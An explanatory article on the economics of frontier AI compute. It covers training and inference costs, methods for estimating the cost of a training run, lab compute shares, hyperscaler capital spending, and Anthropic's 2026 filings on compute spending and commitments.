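# Government and corporate willingness to pay for frontier AI compute

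## What does willingness to pay for frontier AI compute mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Building one and running it for millions of users takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to power them. People in the field call this computing power *compute*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, describes it as a frontier lab's main input. How fast AI improves therefore depends partly on how much companies and governments will pay for compute. Economists define *willingness to pay* as the most a buyer would pay for a given quantity of a good, regardless of the seller's price.

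### Compute, training and inference

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that perform many calculations at once. Engineers count those calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The largest models have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) to make.

In *training*, the developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve its predictions. A frontier training run is the largest and last of these computations for a leading model. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. *Inference* is using the finished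 model to answer a question, write code or do other work.

A common approximation, which Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, adopt for their economic model of an AI lab, gives a sense of the sizes. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Inference takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter and each token processed. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. Training it takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the lab would have to serve 60 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training did. (Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers both figures.)

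A lab pays for training before it has a product, based on a guess about what the product will earn, whereas much of its inference bill grows with the number of customers. Training and inference use the same chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides a lab's compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety, and compute used for one is unavailable to the others until the job ends.

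### Willingness, ability, spending and commitments

Dollar figures for an AI company's compute often refer to different things. Suppose a lab expects a year's use of a cluster of chips to add $5 billion to its future profits, in today's money. The most it would pay for that year is $5 billion, which is its *willingness to pay*. Its income, its reserves, the loans it could get and the shares it could sell come to $3 billion, which is its *ability to pay*. The cluster's owner charges it $2 billion for the year, which is its *actual spending*. The lab has signed for five years at that price, so its *commitments* are $10 billion.

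An outsider who sees the $2 billion learns only that the lab was willing and able to pay at least that much when it signed. Willingness and ability to pay are better treated separately here, though textbooks often combine them, because one can change without the other. A boom in share prices raises what a lab can pay without changing what the chips are worth to it, while a discovery that makes compute more useful raises the chips' value to the lab even if nobody will lend it money. Budgets can constrain established companies too. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, fell 95% in the year to March 2026 as its AI building sped up, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* (2026). Amazon can keep building, but it would have to fund a larger part of any further increase from reserves or borrowing.

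Actual spending can be measured in more than one way. A company that buys chips records the whole price as *capital expenditure*, or capex, at the time of purchase. But the chips are used for years on many jobs, so an analyst finds the cost of one job by spreading the price over the chips' life and charging the job its share, the *amortised cost*. If a lab pays $4 billion for a cluster with a four-year life and uses all of it for one three-month training run, its capex is $4 billion and the run's amortised cost is $250 million. With a two-year life, the same run costs $500 million. The choice of lifetime matters a good deal in practice, since roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capex goes on short-lived assets, as Tunguz (2026) notes in *Microsoft Resells the Frontier*.

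A lab that rents compute avoids the $4 billion outlay but pays more for each training run. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates the cost of frontier training runs from amortised hardware and energy, and again from cloud rental rates. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average.

A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy or lease capacity in future years, often payable whether or not the buyer uses it. It reflects what the buyer expected at signing that the capacity would be worth. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, an early December 2026 news report in The Information based on talks with people who trade GPUs, describes developers that appear to have committed to more than they can use. Such a developer is spending more on its surplus servers than it would now be willing to pay. Other contracts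 are less binding than their headline value suggests. PitchBook (2026), a financial-data firm, reports that either side can end the compute contract between the AI lab Anthropic and SpaceX with 90 days' notice, but estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

### Why spending understates willingness to pay in a shortage

A demand curve shows how much buyers would purchase at each price. In the invented example below, each buyer wants one block of a million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

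| Buyer | Most it would pay per GPU-hour | Most it would pay for its block |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 million |
| B | $8 | $8 million |
| C | $6 | $6 million |
| D | $4 | $4 million |
| E | $2 | $2 million |

Suppose chips and electricity are plentiful and sellers charge $4. Buyers A to D each buy a block and together spend $16 million. They would have paid up to $28 million, so spending is less than willingness to pay even in an ordinary market. Economists call the $12 million difference consumer surplus.

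Now let a lack of power connections cut the supply to two blocks. If sellers keep the price at $4, because of long contracts or to hold on to customers, and A and B get the blocks, spending drops to $8 million. Nobody values compute any less than before; C and D simply have nothing to buy. If sellers instead raise the price until only two buyers are left, it settles somewhere between $6 and $8, say at $7, and spending is $14 million. A and B would have paid $18 million, and the demand from C and D has dropped out of the accounts altogether. An analyst who looked only at spending would see a fall from $16 million and might conclude, wrongly, that buyers had lost interest. (If A and B were much keener, the price could climb so far that total spending rose during the shortage. It would still not exceed what they were willing to pay.)

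Such a shortage can last. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, so higher prices today bring little new capacity during that time.

For much of 2026, the large cloud companies said demand for computing capacity exceeded supply. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the company was "compute constrained in the near term" and that cloud revenue would have been higher with more capacity, The Next Web reported. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand from paying customers and the companies' own projects exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft was still reporting a shortage in July, according to Tunguz.

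Prices are probably better evidence of demand than what executives tell shareholders, since executives have reasons to talk demand up. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reported that the cloud company raised its hourly rates for four GPU models by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026. By the end of November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A few weeks of falling rental rates are not enough to tell whether the excess will last. If it does, unmet demand will account for less of the gap between spending and willingness to pay, and developers with old commitments may end up paying too much.

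### Who the buyers are

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy or rent computing capacity to train and serve models. Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which run data centres at the largest scale, buy the chips, buildings and power. They use some of the capacity themselves, and the cloud companies among them rent out the rest. Alphabet is also an AI lab.

Investors and lenders buy shares and debt, which are claims on future profits, rather than compute. Their funding largely determines how much a lab can pay for compute. Cottier and colleagues named investment as a potential bottleneck because developers will find it hard to raise the capital unless investors believe the returns will justify the cost.

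Businesses that use models buy subscriptions or pay by the token, and a lab's demand for compute comes largely from their demand for models. Hao and Merrill assume that each customer has a minimum quality below which a model is useless to it, so a better model brings in customers who previously paid nothing. They write the price of a token as *p* = *ωf*(*q*) − *δt*, where *q* is the quality of the model, *t* is the number of tokens sold, *f* is a function that rises with quality, and *ω* and *δ* are constants. A better model raises the whole demand curve, while selling more tokens requires a lower price to reach customers who value them less.

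Governments buy computing for civilian researchers and agencies, access to models for public services, and sometimes domestic capacity to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Militaries buy models and secure capacity for work such as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Much of the benefit militaries hope for is an advantage over a rival, which has no market price, so their willingness to pay cannot be calculated from commercial profits.

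These buyers' budgets can't be added together to get total spending, because the same dollar would be counted several times. For example, a bank may pay a subscription fee to a lab, which pays a hyperscaler, which pays a chipmaker.

### From dollars to capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the path from money to model performance into two conversions. Hardware price performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into performance. Forecasters commonly simplify this into two multiplications:

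*training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar*

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

Effective compute is the number of operations that an older set of methods would have needed to match a training run's result. If this year's methods need a third as many operations as last year's, algorithmic efficiency has risen from 1 to 3.

In the example below, spending on a training run doubles in a year while hardware improves by 30%. The starting values are round numbers.

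| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | $100 million | $200 million | × 2 |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | × 1.3 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | × 2.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | × 7.8 |

At 30% a year, hardware improvements alone would take more than two and a half years to match the immediate effect of doubling the budget. The rates of 1.3 and 3 are common estimates, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites similar rates based on different evidence, the falling price of running a model that reaches a fixed test score.

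Both rates vary. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates the hardware gain since 2023 at 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, the 2.6 in the example would become 2.98. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The estimate also relies on the peak speeds in chip specifications, and real workloads can run well below those. Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the saving from a new method as a function of the amount of compute, since some methods save more in large runs than in small ones. On that view, a single multiplier of 3 is right for only one size of run.

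FLOP per dollar depends on demand as well as on engineering. When cloud companies raise rental prices by 20%, a dollar buys 17% fewer operations on the same chips. If every lab doubles its budget in a year when the supply of chips is fixed, much of the extra money goes to higher prices, and the labs' combined compute hardly grows.

### Why forecasts of AI progress need it

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. These rates imply that FLOP per dollar has grown about 1.43-fold a year, close to the separate measurement from chip sales. By this rough estimate, spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. If budgets were frozen and hardware kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase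 in training compute would take about six and a half years instead of less than a year and a half.

A forecaster who extends the 5-fold trend therefore assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that someone will keep paying 3.5 times as much each year. That assumption cannot hold indefinitely, and how long it holds depends on how much buyers think the next model is worth and how much money they can raise.

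A buyer can also wait for the price to fall. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a given accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the rates in the worked example, the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $26 million a year later. Paying the full price makes sense mainly for a buyer who gains from having the capability early, and early access is much of what distinguishes frontier compute from compute in general.

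A forecaster also cannot estimate spending and hardware performance per dollar independently and then multiply them, because in Hao and Merrill's model spending depends on the hardware. A profit-seeking lab with ample data spends more on training when hardware improves, because each dollar now improves the product further. A lab that has run out of useful data spends less, because it trains the same model as before, and a 30% gain in FLOP per dollar cuts its training bill by 23%.

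## What does a frontier training run cost?

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two cost estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One is $40 million, which covers electricity for the final training run and the value the hardware lost during it. The other is $800 million, the price of buying the hardware. Neither includes researchers' pay or earlier experiments. Costs quoted for other models differ for the same reasons, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

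### Three ways to estimate the cost

The paper's preferred method starts from the price of a chip. The rest of the server (processors, memory, wiring and the seller's markup) brings the price to about 1.64 times that of the chip alone, and the network between servers adds another 23%. Cottier and colleagues then write the hardware down at the rate at which newer chips become cheaper for the same work, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A cluster that is a year old when the run starts is worth about 72% of its purchase price. The run's share of that value is roughly

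*hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

where chip-hours are GPU-hours for any kind of AI chip, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the fraction of its value that a chip loses in a year on this approximation. Electricity comes on top: chip-hours, times the average power each chip and its share of the server draw, times an allowance for cooling, times the price per kilowatt-hour.

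Google's own chips, called TPUs, are hard to price because Google has never sold them. The paper uses about $5,000 a chip, a middle value between their likely manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU, and treats the results as less certain than those for GPUs.

A simpler way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply its chip-hours by an hourly cloud rental rate, which already covers electricity and networking. Cottier and colleagues used the rates for three-year commitments because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below list prices. Even so, the method overstates the cost for a developer that owns its chips or has a private deal with a cloud company.

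The third method estimates the cost of a model's whole development. It multiplies the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to account for experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments. It then adds staff costs, which are estimated from each model's list of contributors, the share of their time they probably spent on it, and typical pay of about $330,000 a year including equity. This method takes much more work, and the paper applies it to only four models.

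The paper could check these estimates against developers' own figures for only two models, both small by current standards. For OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, the training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the paper's estimates were $1.5 million using rental prices and $700,000 using the amortised method. For the other model, BLOOM, the amortised estimate was closer than the rental one. The paper's range for an amortised estimate on GPUs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so GPT-4's cost, estimated at $40 million, could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million.

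### What the estimates showed up to 2024

In June 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Their estimates covered up to 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. The revised paper covers 41 models and gives the same growth rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

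Other selections of models give faster growth. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the rate to about 3-fold a year. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) covers the largest models, and its doubling time is equivalent to 2.8-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's current rate for language models since 2020 is 3.5-fold a year. The choice of models and starting year probably explains much of this spread, and forecasters should say which rate they use.

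In the first version of the study, hardware made up 47% to 67% of the full development cost of the four models, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. The staff share depends on how employees' equity is valued, and excluding equity lowers it to 19% to 33%. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study warns against applying their staff shares to later models.

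### A worked example

Suppose a lab buys 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Servers and networking double the price (1.64 × 1.23 ≈ 2, using the factors above), so the cluster costs $5 billion. The lab expects it to last four years, or 1,460 days, and uses all of it for a 100-day training run.

The run's share of the hardware is $5 billion × 100 ÷ 1,460 = $342 million.

The electricity estimate uses Epoch AI's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip. Each chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, the rest of the equipment multiplies that by 2.03 and cooling multiplies it by a further 1.2. Average power use is about three-quarters of the maximum, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Over 240 million chip-hours, the cluster uses 307 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $31 million at 10 cents each. This brings the amortised cost of the run to $373 million.

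The same run can be priced in several other ways. The table assumes a rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, development compute of 2.2 times that of the final run, and staff costs of $300 million.

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the final run | $31 million |
| Final run, amortised hardware and electricity | $373 million |
| Final run, at rental prices | $480 million |
| Whole development, amortised compute and staff | $1.1 billion |
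| Purchase of the cluster | $5 billion |

Buying the cluster costs 13 times the amortised cost of the run. A shorter run would raise this ratio, to about 45 at 30 days. For GPT-4, the ratio was 20.

The cluster's service life is also a guess. Assuming two years instead of four nearly doubles the amortised cost to $716 million, and assuming six lowers it to $259 million. The declining-value formula in Cottier and colleagues gives $473 million for a new cluster and about $350 million for a year-old one.

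Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether it can enter the field needs to know the purchase price of the hardware, unless it can rent. Someone asking whether a model will earn back its cost needs the amortised cost of the whole development, since revenue has to cover the failed experiments too.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour would cost $490 million, and adding depreciation and electricity gives the same total. Both methods use the same chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement is only limited confirmation of the figure.

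The estimated training cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released early the next year, has a much wider range. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $390 million. The total could run from $130 million, using all the low values, to $1.2 billion, using all the high ones, though the inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction.

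OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, broke the pattern. Its final training run probably used less compute than its predecessor's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in *post-training*, the developer improves it on selected tasks. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason step by step made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million.

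OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Although OpenAI saved money on the final run, its spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

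If the cost of the most expensive run had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it would have reached about $310 million by July 2025. Grok 4 cost well over that. The trend would have reached about $740 million by July 2026, but the writer Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data, which runs to that month, shows a record of only about ten times GPT-4's cost. That is growth of about 2-fold a year, at the bottom of the paper's interval. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

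The published record kept up with the trend until mid-2025 and then fell behind. But the record is incomplete, and it might omit a billion-dollar model trained in 2026 if the lab didn't disclose its chips or the length of the run. A lab could have afforded such a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A single run has quite possibly cost more than $1 billion, but the public estimates can't confirm it.

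Executives' figures range from tens of millions of dollars to $5 billion, so they don't settle what a frontier run costs. In spring 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. That is more than twice the central estimate for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, Amodei also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, cost "a few $10M's to train". In August 2026 Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*.

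Patel gave no method, but the range can be roughly compared with the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the upfront cost spread over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year, or $2.3 billion for 100 days' use of the whole site. Patel's range would fit either a training run somewhat larger than that or a much smaller run together with all the research behind it.

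### How a lab's compute bill divides

The final training run is a small part of what a lab spends on compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes 9.6% of the research and development figure to the final runs of released models. Of every $100 OpenAI spent on compute, about $7 went to those runs, $26 to inference and $67 to other research and development.

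The $5 billion estimate depends partly on an assumption. It is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's spending was still a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. If the period were four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would make up an even smaller share.

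Epoch AI has compiled similar figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports in late 2025. The others come from documents that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
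| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Inference takes up a larger share of a company's compute as the company gains customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

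Most research and development compute goes to small-scale experiments, synthetic training data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and models that labs never release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has described small-scale tests as essential before a lab commits to a long pre-training run. Some observers it quotes suspect that Grok 4, despite its large amount of training data, was not much better than smaller rivals because it lacked improvements that other labs had found through such experiments.

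A company that follows the leaders can copy what worked, so one would expect final runs to take a larger share of its budget than of theirs. Denain and Wu found 22.6% at MiniMax, which fits that expectation, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which barely does. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate for its video models and falls to about 12% without them. Three companies are too few to establish the pattern, but all three spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

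These are shares of money, and shares of operations would look different. Denain and Wu convert between the two with

*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $225 million. At 10% they cost about $560 million. Experiments tend to have low utilisation, because chips sit idle between jobs and when a job fails, so final runs make up a larger share of the operations than of the bill.

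Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, because the model must run inference to generate attempts at many tasks. An algorithm then strengthens whatever led to success. None of these breakdowns lists reinforcement learning separately. For the o-series, the first reasoning models OpenAI built on GPT-4o, Epoch AI could only assume that reinforcement learning took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train GPT-4o.

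The share has probably risen since. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after two tenfold increases. After that, it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. No good public figure exists for the share at the end of 2026.

### Shared clusters and reused models

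The amortised method treats a run as occupying a whole cluster for a limited time, which made sense when one run filled a company's largest cluster. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single site could complete that many runs in a month. Experiments, training runs and customers' requests can now share the same chips, so the cost of one run depends on how much the other work uses them.

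The $342 million hardware cost in the worked example is based on the cluster doing useful work every day of its life. If the cluster is idle a quarter of the time, its cost is spread over fewer working days, and the run's share rises to $456 million. But a lab that trains at night on capacity its customers don't need then pays little extra beyond electricity.

Reuse between models is harder to account for. Suppose a lab spends $400 million on pre-training a base model and then $40 million on each of three products derived from it. The third product cost $40 million counting only the additional spending, $173 million if the three products share the base model's cost equally, and $440 million if the measure is what a newcomer would have to spend to replicate it from scratch. All three figures are defensible. Economists call the $400 million a joint cost, and there is no uniquely correct way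 to divide it among the products.

Anyone compiling data on training costs needs a rule for what counts as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, made R1 by post-training V3. Synthetic data complicates the count further. If a large model generates training data for a small one, part of the large model's cost arguably belongs to the small one, whose final run will look cheap without it.

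The cost of a single run gives a rough lower limit on what a lab must spend to produce a model of that size, and it can be compared over time if it is calculated the same way each time. A lab's yearly compute bill is a better measure of willingness to pay, because the lab decides on its total capacity first and divides it up afterwards.

### The labs' share of the world's AI compute

Frontier labs are also not the only large users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

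Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
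| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. The labs therefore probably used less than half, but this depends on the installation delay, which nobody has measured well.

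The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for other things. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs a lot of compute to choose the posts and ads its users see. Smaller language-model developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

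OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's grew about 4-fold in 2025, while the world's grew about 3-fold. At those rates, two labs that started with 20% of the total would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Until then, they could expand partly by outbidding other users for chips that manufacturers would have made anyway. After that, their computing power could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply.

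## How much do companies spend on AI compute, and where does the money come from?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI hardware, including a large part of what the independent labs use. In late October 2026, the four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects that year, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

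### What the hyperscalers spend

| Company | Expected capex, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion |

These forecasts cover all capital spending and don't separate out AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example, and all four companies also buy ordinary servers. AI therefore accounts for less than the total, though probably for most of its recent growth. But capital spending excludes much of the capacity that a company rents from others. The forecasts also may not cover exactly the same months, since Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

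Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 billion, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company wants less compute. It told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents was arriving later than planned (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Meta raised the low end of its range by $5 billion, and Alphabet repeated that it would spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

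Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five times its expected capex for 2026, though some of the commitments may not be for AI.

### What Anthropic pays for compute

Capex figures show what hyperscalers pay for equipment, but not what a lab pays to use it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the most detailed evidence of a lab's payments. An S-1 is the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it twice in November.

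Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for each dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue. In 2025 it spent $1.60 for each dollar, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

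The November amendments added the third quarter. In the table below, the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
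| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

About half of the third quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, went on capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. The company says such capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It does not give the premium. If it were 50%, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. (A $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which involved no cash, also contributed to the loss.)

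This is unusually direct evidence of willingness to pay. Anthropic could have turned customers away or slowed its research, but it paid the premium. The purchases also brought in less revenue per dollar, at least at first. Revenue rose by $3.14 for each extra dollar of compute between the first and second quarters, and by $1.26 between the second and third. Some of the extra compute went to research on models Anthropic had yet to sell, so the lower figure doesn't mean that serving another customer had become barely profitable. But a lab that considered only the current quarter's profit would have had much less reason to keep buying.

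Reports differ on how Anthropic's compute spending divides between serving customers and research. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts the first-half cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and of computing for research at $9.7 billion. The total of $12.1 billion exceeds the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure, a figure that also appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as pay.

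Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half came mostly from revaluing debt, and little of it from compute. Amazon holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares, and when the shares rise in value, Anthropic must record a larger debt. These revaluations came to $94.3 billion in the nine months to September (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*).

OpenAI, the other large independent lab, expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months and would reach about $29 billion for the year if its fourth quarter only matched its third. The figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but OpenAI's budget appears to be well over 1.5 times Anthropic's.

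### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In its amendment of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts expected in the first year and by the end of 2030. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
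|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The amount averaged in the last figure declines over time, because the contracts with Google, Microsoft and Amazon end between 2033 and 2036, while some power and data-centre agreements last 20 years.

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for the first year of compute, so it has to grow or use its savings. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates revenue over the same twelve months under two scenarios. Revenue totals $193.6 billion if it keeps growing by 47% a quarter, and $81.7 billion in a scenario where growth slows. The lower total would cover the compute but leave only $11 billion for everything else.

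The period after that is more demanding. To spend $117 billion a year on compute and keep that spending at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its current rate. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, so a further tripling by the late 2020s is plausible. But growth has begun to slow, with revenue rising by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after a rise of $6.8 billion in the second.

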